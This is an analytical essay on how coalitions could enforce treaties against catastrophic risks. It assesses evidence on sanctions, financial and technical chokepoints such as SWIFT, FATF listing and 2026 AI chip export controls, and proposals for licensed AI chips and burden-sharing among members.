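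Threats matter a little less than Drezner predicted. Of the 576 successes under the broader definition, 262 came before any sanctions began. The success rate was about 46 percent in cases that stopped at a threat and about 37 percent in cases where sanctions followed. Almost half of the 1,412 cases were trade disputes, which Pape would exclude. A country's willingness to drop a tariff under pressure is little evidence of whether it would close a weapons laboratory.

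Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025) list 1,547 sanctions cases from 1950 to 2023 in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, the largest such collection, and judge success mainly by what the sanctioning governments or the United Nations declared. The New York Times (2022) reported that, in an earlier version, about half of the stated goals were at least partly achieved and about 35 percent were completely achieved. Two researchers who worked on the database warned the newspaper that these judgments are partly subjective. Governments also have an interest in calling a policy a success when they want to end it.

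| | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pape | 85 cases, 1914–1990 | A significant concession that force or other causes do not explain better | 6% |
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 attempts, 1914–2000 | At least a modest contribution to a goal at least partly achieved | 34% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1,412 threats and sanctions, 1945–2005 | The target gives in, at least partly | 27%, or 38% of known outcomes |
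| Morgan and colleagues, broad | The same | The target gives in or negotiates a settlement | 41%, or 56% of known outcomes |
| Global Sanctions Data Base, in The New York Times | Imposed sanctions since 1950 | Official statements that the goal was at least partly met | About half |

These figures exclude governments that obeyed without receiving a specific threat. Felbermayr and colleagues point out that many governments may have decided against a nuclear test or an invasion because they expected sanctions. This deterrence could be the most important effect of sanctions, but nobody can count it, because most countries that have never tested a nuclear weapon probably never wanted to.

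### What sanctions can obtain

Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions worked in 51 percent of attempts to win modest changes, such as freeing a political prisoner. They worked in 31 percent of attempts to change a regime or make it more democratic, 31 percent of attempts to weaken a country's military, and 21 percent of attempts to stop a minor military adventure. Similarly, in the Global Sanctions Data Base, sanctions meant to prevent a war succeeded more often than sanctions meant to end one.

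Relations before the dispute also matter. Hufbauer and colleagues report that 46 percent of sanctions attempts against friendly countries succeeded, but only 19 percent of those against hostile ones. Seven of the nine successes against hostile countries involved military force or the threat of it. Democracies gave in more often than autocracies (47 percent versus 28 percent).

Closing a virus laboratory could be a modest demand or a very large one, depending on why the government wants the laboratory. South Korea gave up its reprocessing plant under American and Canadian pressure, but it was an ally that relied on American troops for its defence. Taiwan, which also depended on the United States, promised in the same period to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel but, according to Pape, continued. A hostile government that sees the laboratory as protection against invasion would be a much harder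 case, as North Korea's nuclear programme suggests.

Studies disagree about how much it helps to impose higher costs on the target. In Hufbauer and colleagues' statistical tests, the cost to the target was one of the more reliable predictors of success, but Pape found no significant link. In the eight cases where sanctions cost the target at least 4.6 percent of its national income, he counted only Nepal as a clear success. Felbermayr and colleagues suggest that both the stakes and the costs are hard to measure. A government may accept heavy losses for something it values more, and researchers may overstate those losses if they ignore new trade with other countries.

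Joint action seems to make sanctions more likely to succeed. Under the strict definition of success used by Morgan and colleagues, 51 percent of multilateral efforts succeeded, compared with 31 percent of efforts by a single country. But countries may also find it easier to unite when the demand is reasonable or the target is weak, so the gain may be smaller against a great power with something important to protect.

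### Russia since 2022

Russia is the best recent test of sanctions on a large economy. For months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies warned Russia of severe sanctions, but it invaded anyway. They then froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, barred major Russian banks from much of their business abroad, banned exports of advanced technology to Russia and later capped the price of Russian oil. Scholars almost universally expected these measures to hurt Russia without driving it out of Ukraine, according to Felbermayr and colleagues, and Russian troops were still there more than four years after the invasion.

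Russia's economy shrank by about 1.4 percent in 2022, then grew strongly as the government spent heavily on the war. The European Commission estimates that it grew by 4.9 percent in 2024 and 1 percent in 2025. By autumn 2026, forecasters expected the slow growth to continue, according to the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026), Meduza's *IMF lowers forecast for Russia’s economic growth* (2026) and the Russian news agency Interfax's report on the Commission's forecast (*Еврокомиссия ухудшила прогнозы роста ВВП России на 2026 и 2027 годы*).

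| Forecast | Published in 2026 | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Russian Economic Development Ministry** | Late September | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| **World Bank** | Early October | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| **Bank of Finland institute** | 5 October | About 1% | About 0.5% |
| **International Monetary Fund** | 13 October | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| **European Commission** | 17 November | 0.6% | 0.6% |

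Growth figures can hide a good deal of damage, because making a shell adds to measured output but does nothing for living standards. Atlantic Council's *The Russian economy in 2025* (2025) says the economy had been overheating since late 2023, with inflation so persistent that the central bank raised interest rates to 21 percent. The Commission estimates that investment fell by 8.1 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. But BOFIT judged in October that Russia could still pay for the war and produce what it needed, even though the government's deficits were becoming harder to finance.

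Nobody knows exactly how much of this damage comes from sanctions. Chatham House's *The ‘Fortress Russia’ economy has adapted well to pressure* (2025) estimates that Russia's output was about 12 percent lower in 2025 than it might have been, but attributes the gap to a decade of President Putin's policies rather than to sanctions alone. *Monitoring of Russia’s Economic Outlook* (2025), from the Gaidar Institute in Moscow, cites published estimates that sanctions slow growth by no more than one or two percentage points a year in the short term. In the institute's *Alexander Firanchuk explained how to assess the impact of sanctions*, Firanchuk warns that comparing Russia with an imagined Russia without the shock mixes the effect of sanctions with that of government spending. By 2026, Ukrainian strikes on oil facilities were also contributing to the damage.

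Trade with countries outside the coalition partly offset the effect of the sanctions on Russia. Felbermayr and colleagues quote figures showing that China and India bought 26 percent of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75 percent in early 2023. Yalcin and colleagues found that sanctions reduced Russia's trade with the sanctioning countries by a relatively small amount on average, and that the effect varied greatly. They also estimate that trading with China, India and Turkey became so much easier for Russia that the gains could outweigh its losses. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the strain on Russia's budget, but trade volumes do not measure everything a country loses when it can no longer buy certain technology.

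Chatham House blames weak secondary sanctions, which are penalties on third parties that keep trading with the target. Companies and banks that helped Russia could earn a lot and risked little. The coalition also hesitated over oil sanctions, its most powerful weapon, because a complete ban might have raised prices for everyone. It chose a price cap instead, which let Western companies ship and insure Russian oil only if it sold below a set price. The European Union cut its cap from $60 to $47.60 a barrel in September 2025, according to Kyiv School of Economics' *2025 Year End Assessment* (2026).

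Russia avoided the oil price cap with a "shadow fleet" of tankers that hid their ownership or insurance. Several European countries responded with tighter checks, and around the start of 2026 France, working with Britain, seized a tanker that it accused of flying a false flag. By then, economic enforcement had come to rely on boarding ships. High world energy prices still supported Russia's economy later that year, so if a coalition cannot replace a violator's exports, events outside its control may increase the violator's revenue.

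### The harm to civilians

The trade embargo on Iraq in the 1990s was the harshest of the modern era. Pape reports that it cost the country 48 percent of its national income for more than five years. A 1999 survey by the Iraqi government and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, suggested that child mortality had more than doubled in most of the country. Commentators concluded that the sanctions had killed half a million children.

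Surveys after the 2003 invasion found no such rise. In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the 1999 figures to turn opinion against the sanctions. Iraqis still suffered severe poverty, and many depended on government food rations, which gave the regime another way to control them. A future violator would have the same motive to exaggerate deaths, so the virus treaty would need its own health surveys.

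In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Global Health*, Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. They estimated that sanctions imposed without UN approval were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year, with a margin of error of roughly 200,000. The effect was strongest for young children. They found no clear effect from UN sanctions.

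The main objection is that countries usually come under sanctions because something is already going wrong, and a coup, civil war or reckless government can raise death rates by itself. Rodríguez and colleagues tried to separate these causes with several statistical methods, such as tracking mortality before and after sanctions began, but none can rule out that a crisis caused both the sanctions and the deaths. Felbermayr and colleagues add that much of the sanctions literature has ignored this problem, and that standard methods can give biased results when sanctions start and stop at different times. The total number of deaths is therefore uncertain, but an effect of zero is much harder to believe, because sanctions can reduce the income that pays for food, clean water and medicine.

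Because sanctions often fail, they can kill more people than they save, even when the danger is enormous. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 percent chance of causing a pandemic that kills ten million people, an expected toll of 100,000 deaths. A full embargo with a 20 percent chance of closing the laboratory in time would save 20,000 lives on average but cause 50,000 deaths. It would be justified only if its chance of success were above 50 percent, or if the example it set prevented enough breaches elsewhere.

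Targeted sanctions are meant to avoid this choice. They freeze the assets of leaders, stop them from travelling, or ban sales to particular firms and industries. In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes. Such exemptions help, but a bank may still refuse a lawful payment for medicine because it fears a fine for a mistake.

Experts disagree about whether milder, targeted sanctions work as well as broad ones. CNAS, a Washington research centre, reported in 2019 that conventional trade and financial sanctions produce some meaningful change about 40 percent of the time, and most targeted sanctions about 20 percent. Felbermayr and colleagues cite research that finds targeted sanctions more successful than broad ones. The two kinds of sanction often accompany different demands, so simply comparing their success rates cannot show which works better.

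A travel ban on ten officials gives a small value of *C* in the deterrence condition, so it can hardly outweigh a weapons programme that the whole leadership supports. A ban on specialised laboratory equipment looks more promising because it can delay the work without impoverishing the population.

### Economic threats in place of military ones

The Global Stability Network, a group of economists and security researchers, wants governments to rely more on economic deterrence and less on military threats, though it does not propose abolishing military deterrence. Countries would announce in advance which economic penalties would follow particular acts of aggression. They would also deepen trade with potential enemies, so that each side had more to lose. Bess would likewise rely on sanctions against nuclear-armed great powers.

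The network's best argument is that a government can reverse a mistaken tariff, whereas a false alarm in a nuclear crisis could kill millions of people within hours. Armies also cost money and have few other uses, while trade makes both sides richer in peacetime. Governments can start with a small economic penalty to show they are serious, which is much more dangerous to do with missiles.

Warning of sanctions in advance is a sensible improvement on usual practice. Felbermayr and colleagues report that threats work better when the demand is clear and the expected cost is high. Before the invasion of Ukraine, Western leaders promised severe consequences but did not publicly commit to freezing Russia's reserves. Russia's foreign minister later said that nobody had predicted the freeze. A penalty can still hurt a target that did not expect it, but it cannot have deterred that target. The drawback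 of advance warning is that a government that knows which assets are at risk can move them first.

Mutual economic dependence is a less reliable basis for enforcement. The European Union was Russia's largest trading partner in 2021, but the prospect of losing that market did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine the next year. Dependence also restrains the countries that threaten sanctions. If two economies of similar size would each lose $500 billion, the violator may expect the other side to back down. Each use of sanctions also encourages potential targets to store goods, find other suppliers and pay in other currencies, which weakens later threats.

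The network also relies on economic hardship to threaten a regime's survival, and mentions the Romanian revolution of 1989. But Pape finds that nationalism often leads people to endure hardship, and that even heavy bombing has rarely made them rise against their rulers. The network's example of economic power is the Arab oil embargo of 1973, which helped quadruple oil prices and cause a deep recession. The network concedes that the embargo did not achieve its original aims, and Pape counts it as a failure because the United States and the Netherlands refused to change their policies towards Israel.

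For catastrophic risks, deterrence has to work almost every time. Suppose ten governments are tempted to start a forbidden virus programme, and an economic threat has a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, far better than any success rate in the table. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is only about 35 percent. Economic threats could still prevent many breaches, and they would be safer than military threats if a false accusation or a misunderstanding set them off. But the coalition would also need inspectors to catch the remaining violators early, and control over equipment that violators could not easily replace.

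## Cutting violators off from shared technical and financial systems

A few operators can cut a country off from a shared network almost at once, while a trade embargo works only if thousands of exporters, shippers and customs officers refuse the violator's business. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment instructions among more than 11,000 banks and other institutions in over 200 countries and territories. A bank that can't exchange these messages has trouble paying anyone abroad, even though SWIFT itself moves no money. In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks two days after the European Union ordered it to.

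A government can't stockpile access to shared systems the way it can stockpile goods before an embargo. The expelled country also loses far more than any other. In a network of 100 equally important countries, each has 99 links. If the others expel one, it loses all 99, while each of them loses one, about 1 percent of its total. The losses are more even if the expelled country is a large economy or a major energy exporter.

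### Hubs and chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why only a few operators matter. Banks usually join the messaging system that most other banks already use, which makes that system more attractive to the next bank. Most traffic therefore passes through a few hubs, many of them in the United States or Europe. A government with legal power over a hub can read its traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny others access, which they call the chokepoint effect.

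The United States has used SWIFT both to monitor payments and to exclude banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT records to trace terrorist funds, a programme that newspapers revealed in 2006. A coalition against catastrophic risks might value surveillance as much as exclusion, since payments for unusual equipment could expose a secret virus laboratory. But once operators disconnect a bank, its payments move to channels that investigators may be unable to read.

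A cut-off is strongest when a few operators handle most of the traffic, their users have no good substitute, and the operators must obey the coalition's members. Farrell and Newman add that a government needs suitable laws and agencies at home. A hub on its territory is of little use if the government has no authority over the operator.

### Iranian and Russian banks

The 2012 cut-off from SWIFT hurt Iran severely. Its oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, and some of its customers paid in gold or their own currencies. Nobody can say how much of the fall came from the cut-off, because the European Union also stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012 and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled oil payments. Iran did want the connection back, and its negotiators secured the banks' return to SWIFT as part of the 2015 nuclear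 deal. Most were back by early 2016.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and wanted Iranian banks disconnected from SWIFT again. The European Union opposed this and had forbidden European companies to comply with the renewed American sanctions. SWIFT is subject to European law, but it still suspended several Iranian banks that November. The American government was the greater threat to SWIFT because it could have penalised SWIFT's directors and the banks that own it. A coalition that relies on an operator in one member's territory therefore needs to know which other governments can threaten that operator.

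In March 2022 the European Union removed seven Russian banks from SWIFT, and in June it removed three more, including Sberbank, the country's largest. It spared Gazprombank, which handled Europe's payments for Russian gas, and companies could move their business to other Russian banks that were still connected. This partial cut-off is therefore a poor test of a complete one. In 2014 the former Russian finance minister Alexei Kudrin estimated that full exclusion could reduce Russia's output by 5 percent within a year.

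Payment messages are also easier to replace than bank accounts. Two banks can exchange instructions by telex or another secure system, but a dollar payment between them usually passes through accounts at banks in the United States. American officials can block those accounts and fine foreign banks that conceal whose money is moving. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling transactions for Sudan, Iran and Cuba. For most large banks, losing access to dollars would be worse than losing any customer in a sanctioned country.

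### Grey lists and safety ratings

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can lead banks to cut countries off without ordering any operator to disconnect them. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It reviews each country's laws and how well regulators apply them, then puts countries with serious gaps on a grey list and the worst on a black list. Members must apply extra checks to business with blacklisted countries. Trager (2026), a specialist in AI governance at Oxford, explains in *Foreign Affairs* that banks often stop dealing with blacklisted countries altogether, because a mistake could bring a huge fine or make them lose access to dollars.

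In a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that placement on the milder grey list reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. They compared emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, using machine learning to choose which other influences to control for. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found a smaller effect on cross-border payments, which they measured with SWIFT data. Listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before.

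The larger estimate is uncertain because investors are often already worried about a country's banks and government when it is listed. But the list does seem to change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable unlisted countries. A government gives up much less by passing such a law than by closing a weapons programme, and the FATF tells each country what it must do to get off the list.

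The FATF has been much less willing to act against a large country. Its members suspended Russia in 2023. Ukraine asked them to blacklist it that year and again in 2024, but they did not. FATF decisions need consensus, and several members had close ties to Russia.

The US Federal Aviation Administration uses a similar method. Since 1992 it has rated how well other governments supervise their airlines. If a country falls into the lower category, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't use their own flight numbers to sell seats on that country's airlines. Mexico fell into this category in May 2021, changed its aviation law and regained the higher rating in September 2023. Thailand was in the lower category from 2015 to 2025. The penalty is modest, but it gives a government that wants its airlines to grow a steady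 reason to improve its supervision.

The main treaty on civil aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944, goes further on paper. Under Article 87, every member must close its airspace to an airline that the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization has found to be defying a final decision, which makes the penalty close to automatic. But there have been few decisions to enforce, because the Council didn't decide a dispute between states on its merits until 2025, when it found Russia responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17.

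Russia's airlines also kept operating after a cut-off. In 2022 Western governments banned sales of aircraft and spare parts to Russia, and Bermuda, where lessors had registered many of the planes, suspended their safety certificates. Russia put hundreds of the planes on its own register and kept flying them at home. Its airlines got spare parts through other countries or took them from grounded aircraft. They lost most of their Western routes, but Russia could still decide which planes flew over its own territory.

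### ICANN's refusal

Sometimes the operator of a hub refuses to cut a country off. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, coordinates the master list that lets computers find addresses ending in .com, .ru and so on. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains and shut down the servers in Russia that hold copies of the list. ICANN declined two days later, saying that it had to stay neutral, that it had no authority to impose sanctions, and that disconnecting Russia would stop people from reaching reliable information.

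In *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, Pyzyk (2026) recounts that the American government oversaw the internet's naming system until 2016, when it handed this role to an international community of companies, governments and users. The government rarely misused its position. But when the Bush administration blocked the creation of .xxx addresses for pornography in the 2000s, it gave Russia and China an argument for moving control of the internet away from the United States.

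American courts have been cautious as well. In 2016 an appeals court refused to let victims of terrorism seize the national internet domains of Iran, Syria and North Korea to collect damages, because seizing them would have harmed innocent users and could have disrupted the whole domain name system.

Deleting .ru from the internet's master list of domains, as Ukraine wanted, might not have isolated Russia. Russian sites and email would have become hard to reach from abroad, but the cables would still have worked. Russian networks could have used their own copy of the list, and a 2019 law already required them to prepare for a national one. For the virus treaty, operators' legal duty to act should be in place before a crisis starts. The drafters should also exempt some systems, because keeping a single global list of domains is probably worth more than the penalty.

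### Advanced chips in late 2026

Since October 2022, the United States has used its strongest technical chokepoint against China by restricting sales of the chips used to train advanced AI and the machines that make them. After it tightened the rules in 2023, many Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Rented chips are much easier to cut off than purchased ones because their owner can end a customer's access remotely, whereas chips already in China keep working.

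The United States has both loosened and tightened its chip controls this year. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began judging applications for licences to sell certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). China, however, has in effect blocked imports of one such chip, Nvidia's H200, to make its companies buy domestic ones. A new BIS rule on rented computing followed in mid-November. It is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits, according to BIS (2026).

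The rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. That threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the licence requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such a company. Some operators that already serve these customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

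This threshold would be far too high for the draft treaty on artificial superintelligence, which starts monitoring above 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of a size that 750 H100s could reach in about 16 days, at the speed they assume. The American rule slows China's largest projects, but it wasn't designed to keep AI below a safety limit.

The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that the rule almost immediately led bankers to pause work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, and led at least two of Nvidia's server partners to suspend deliveries in South-East Asia. It also quotes an estimate that foreign data centres supply roughly 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI computing power. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* puts that share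 at nearly a quarter and says smuggled chips provide another fifth.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer that rents much of its computing power abroad, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power. Its rival Z.ai has already missed the planned date for its next flagship model. But The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* attributes part of the delay to American companies getting better at stopping rivals from training models on their models' answers.

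The United States is also putting pressure on other governments. It now requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Countries that tolerate evasion may also face American import restrictions or find it harder to buy American technology, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). These threats are a form of secondary sanction.

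The legal basis is less certain. The Bureau had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and it had asked Congress for a new law, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. Data centre operators outside the United States may therefore have grounds to challenge the rule.

An order to cut off only some users can end up cutting off everyone. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to offer two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreigner. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Anthropic concluded it could comply only by shutting both models down worldwide. Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days. If American hospitals or power companies had depended on the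 models, an order aimed at foreign users could have harmed the United States itself.

The chip controls also differ from a treaty penalty because China can't end them by keeping a promise. They may delay its AI programme, but they give it no particular reason to make that programme safer. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that the United States should be ready to threaten such restrictions to win an agreement that limits the pace of AI development in both countries. He argues that the limits should apply to both because China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place.

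### Certifying countries

Several proposals would turn these national controls into an international scheme. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI. He thinks this could work better than the equivalent controls on nuclear goods because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the nuclear items that exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59.

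Trager has developed the idea of certification furthest. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), which he wrote with co-authors, proposed an International AI Organization that would judge whether each country's regulators met common standards. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips and other AI inputs. The plan excluded military AI. That would probably make it easier for governments to accept, but a government could avoid the standards by moving a dangerous project into its defence ministry.

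His *Foreign Affairs* article of December 2026 proposes a version that governments could set up within months. Like the FATF, the new body would begin with a summit declaration instead of a treaty. Its standards might forbid AI models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, and allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict supervision. The body would compare each country's laws with these standards and publish the results, but it would not send inspectors into companies.

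Members would then trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. The Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that print advanced chips, Germany precision optics, and South Korea memory chips. Compliant countries would get better access to AI models and computing power. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site that summarised the article, adds that companies renting out computing power would check their own systems for violations and report them, much as banks report suspicious payments. If every member imposed this duty, companies would not need to fear losing customers to less careful competitors. A worldwide register of computing power could follow.

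The plan is attractive because most of its parts already exist. Anyone can read a country's laws, and a few exporters control the goods. However, the FATF reported in 2022 that although 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, many had serious difficulty making them work. A check of published laws would miss a government that passed the required rules but ignored them in a secret data centre. Trager accepts that the scheme couldn't stop secret state programmes without chip tracking and on-site inspections.

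The United States and China have more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, so Trager would give them permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus. Neither would be exempt from the rules, but if the group also had to agree on which countries to list, each could block its own listing, as in the AI draft treaty. The plan looks better suited to stopping careless developers from moving to lightly regulated countries than to restraining either great power.

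### Chips that need a licence to run

Another group of proposals would build the penalty into the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines export controls and chip registers with chips that stop working unless an authority renews their licence. The coalition could shut down a violator's chips by not renewing their licences, without having to find the chips or enter the building.

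In one design, described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the manufacturer puts thousands of small security circuits on each chip, each controlling a piece of logic the chip needs. A circuit generates a random number, and the licensing authority digitally signs that number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds to an allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit disables its piece of logic and the chip fails. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. In another design, an unlicensed chip keeps running at 1 percent of its normal speed.

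None of these licensing systems is ready. Ansari rated 20 ways to control AI hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most are among the least developed.

| Method | What it would do | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal by data centres** | Ends a customer's access to rented chips | In use, but a customer may find another provider |
| **Inspections on site** | Check declared data centres | Possible now, but they need many staff |
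| **Location checks by software** | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| **Chip register** | Records each chip's owner from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| **Counters on the chip** | Measure how much computing it has done | Needs research; no working prototype |
| **Renewable licences and off-switches** | Disable chips whose licence has expired | Needs research |
| **Joint approval by several governments** | Prevents a large training run until all have signed | Speculative; no prototype |

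Location checks are the most advanced of the methods that need new technology. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than about 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari quotes an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it had begun to track the location of its chips, according to the Hindustan Times article. Tracking could help expose smuggling, but it won't switch off a smuggled chip.

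Licensing would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would then need four years to become sufficiently widespread. If companies started now, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips would have no off-switch in the meantime. A government with good engineers might be able to remove the controls from chips it holds. Ansari thinks it would be enough for tampering to leave visible traces, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use, but inspectors would then need to examine the chips.

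The voting rule for renewing chip licences would matter as much as the engineering. If every government in a group had to approve each renewal, any one of them could shut down another country's chips, including those that run hospitals. If licences renewed automatically unless every government objected, a violator in the group could keep its own chips running by not objecting. Some designers propose a majority vote instead. Many governments would still hesitate to buy machines that foreigners could turn off, and Ansari considers this political objection harder to overcome than the technical problems.

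### Substitutes

Every cut-off also gives its targets, and countries that fear they may be next, a reason to build their own system. The first country expelled gains little by doing so because it has nobody to connect to. But if the network of 100 countries expels 20, and those 20 build their own, each recovers 19 of its 99 links. Their network also becomes more useful to countries that have not been expelled. A coalition that uses this penalty often can therefore weaken it against every later violator.

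Domestic payment systems are the easiest to replace. Visa and Mastercard stopped serving some Russian banks in 2014, so Russia built its own system to process card payments. By the time both companies suspended all their Russian operations in March 2022, Russia had had eight years to prepare, which prevented most of the domestic disruption. Cards issued by Russian banks no longer worked abroad but kept working in Russian shops.

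Payments between countries are harder, because foreign banks have to agree to use the substitute. Russia's alternative to SWIFT had only about 160 foreign users in 20 countries by early 2024. In September 2022 several Turkish banks stopped accepting Russia's Mir cards after an American warning. When the United States threatened in December 2023 to penalise foreign banks that helped Russia's war industry, many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments. Trade between Russia and China still reached about $245 billion in 2024, slightly more than the year before, so the threat seems to have made payments slower and more expensive without stopping them.

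China's system for yuan payments, launched in 2015, handled about 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion) in 2024, over 40 percent more than in 2023. But it processed only about eight million payments that year, whereas SWIFT carries more than 40 million messages on an average day. Many banks still use SWIFT to send instructions for yuan payments. A substitute can fail even with rich sponsors. In 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom created a company called INSTEX to let European firms trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed one transaction, for medical supplies, and closed in 2023.

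Chips are harder to copy than payment software, but China has made progress. Huawei had about a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, roughly double its share two years earlier. The bank UBS, quoted in the Hindustan Times article, expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. If that is right, foreign governments will be able to cut off little more than 10 percent of the market by then, down from 60 percent.

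Chinese chipmakers' market share can overstate China's independence, because their processors may be much slower than the foreign ones they replace. SMIC, which makes Huawei's, can't produce the most advanced processors and has trouble buying the machines needed to make them. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun to produce a kind of memory that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of that output is usable. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA interviewed, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

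It is also uncertain how much of this progress the controls caused. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and might have built one anyway. The best evidence that cut-offs speed up the process comes from the customers. Tencent and Alibaba, which could choose between suppliers while they were able to rent foreign chips, told investors in November 2026 that Chinese developers would have to rely more on domestic chips. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, argues that the United States had gained from letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad, because this drew business away from Chinese chipmakers and gave the United States a chance to observe the data centres.

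Licensed chips would become common in 2032 at the earliest, and by then China might no longer need foreign processors. The off-switch would then restrain Chinese developers only if Chinese manufacturers also installed it. The coalition would therefore need China as a willing member from the start.

A violator may also control a chokepoint. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. In October 2025 it announced broad new export controls on them, then suspended the controls for a year after a truce with the United States. Any coalition that planned to cut China off from chips would first need its own stocks and suppliers of rare earths.

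The virus treaty could slow the search for substitutes by using cut-offs only after a confirmed breach and restoring access as soon as inspectors verified compliance. A government that trusted these limits would have less reason to pay for a second-rate system of its own. This trust is difficult to build when one country also uses the same hubs for its foreign policy. Trade in biology equipment has already split along national lines in one case. In March 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China banned imports of gene-sequencing machines from the American company Illumina, the largest maker. Chinese laboratories could turn to a domestic manufacturer instead. A later threat to withhold Illumina's machines would have little effect on a laboratory that had already replaced them.

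## Duties of coalition members to take part in enforcement

A country that stops trading with a violator loses customers and suppliers. If the sanctions close the violator's virus laboratory, every country is safer, including those that kept trading. Each government would therefore prefer that others impose them. A member that obeys the treaty but leaves the costly sanctions to others is a second-order free rider, and a coalition with too many of them can't punish violators.

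Enforcement also costs some coalition members more than others. Sonali Chowdhry and colleagues, writing for CEPR, a European network of economists, modelled the sanctions that Western countries imposed on Russia in 2014. Small countries such as Estonia and Latvia bore relatively high costs but barely hurt Russia. The United States, Japan and Germany did much more damage relative to their own losses. A small neighbour of the violator therefore has the most to gain by staying out, and can argue that its absence makes no difference.

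### A game with ten members

In a hypothetical coalition of ten equal members, each member that sanctions the violator loses $3 billion a year in trade. Its sanctions slow the violator's programme a little, which is worth $1 billion a year to every member. If all ten take part, each gains $10 billion in safety and loses $3 billion in trade, a net gain of $7 billion. The table shows one member's net gain in billions of dollars.

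| | The other nine impose sanctions | No other member does |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes part** | 7 | −2 |
| **Stays out and goes unpunished** | 9 | 0 |
| **Stays out and the others punish it next year** | About 5 | 0, since nobody punishes it |

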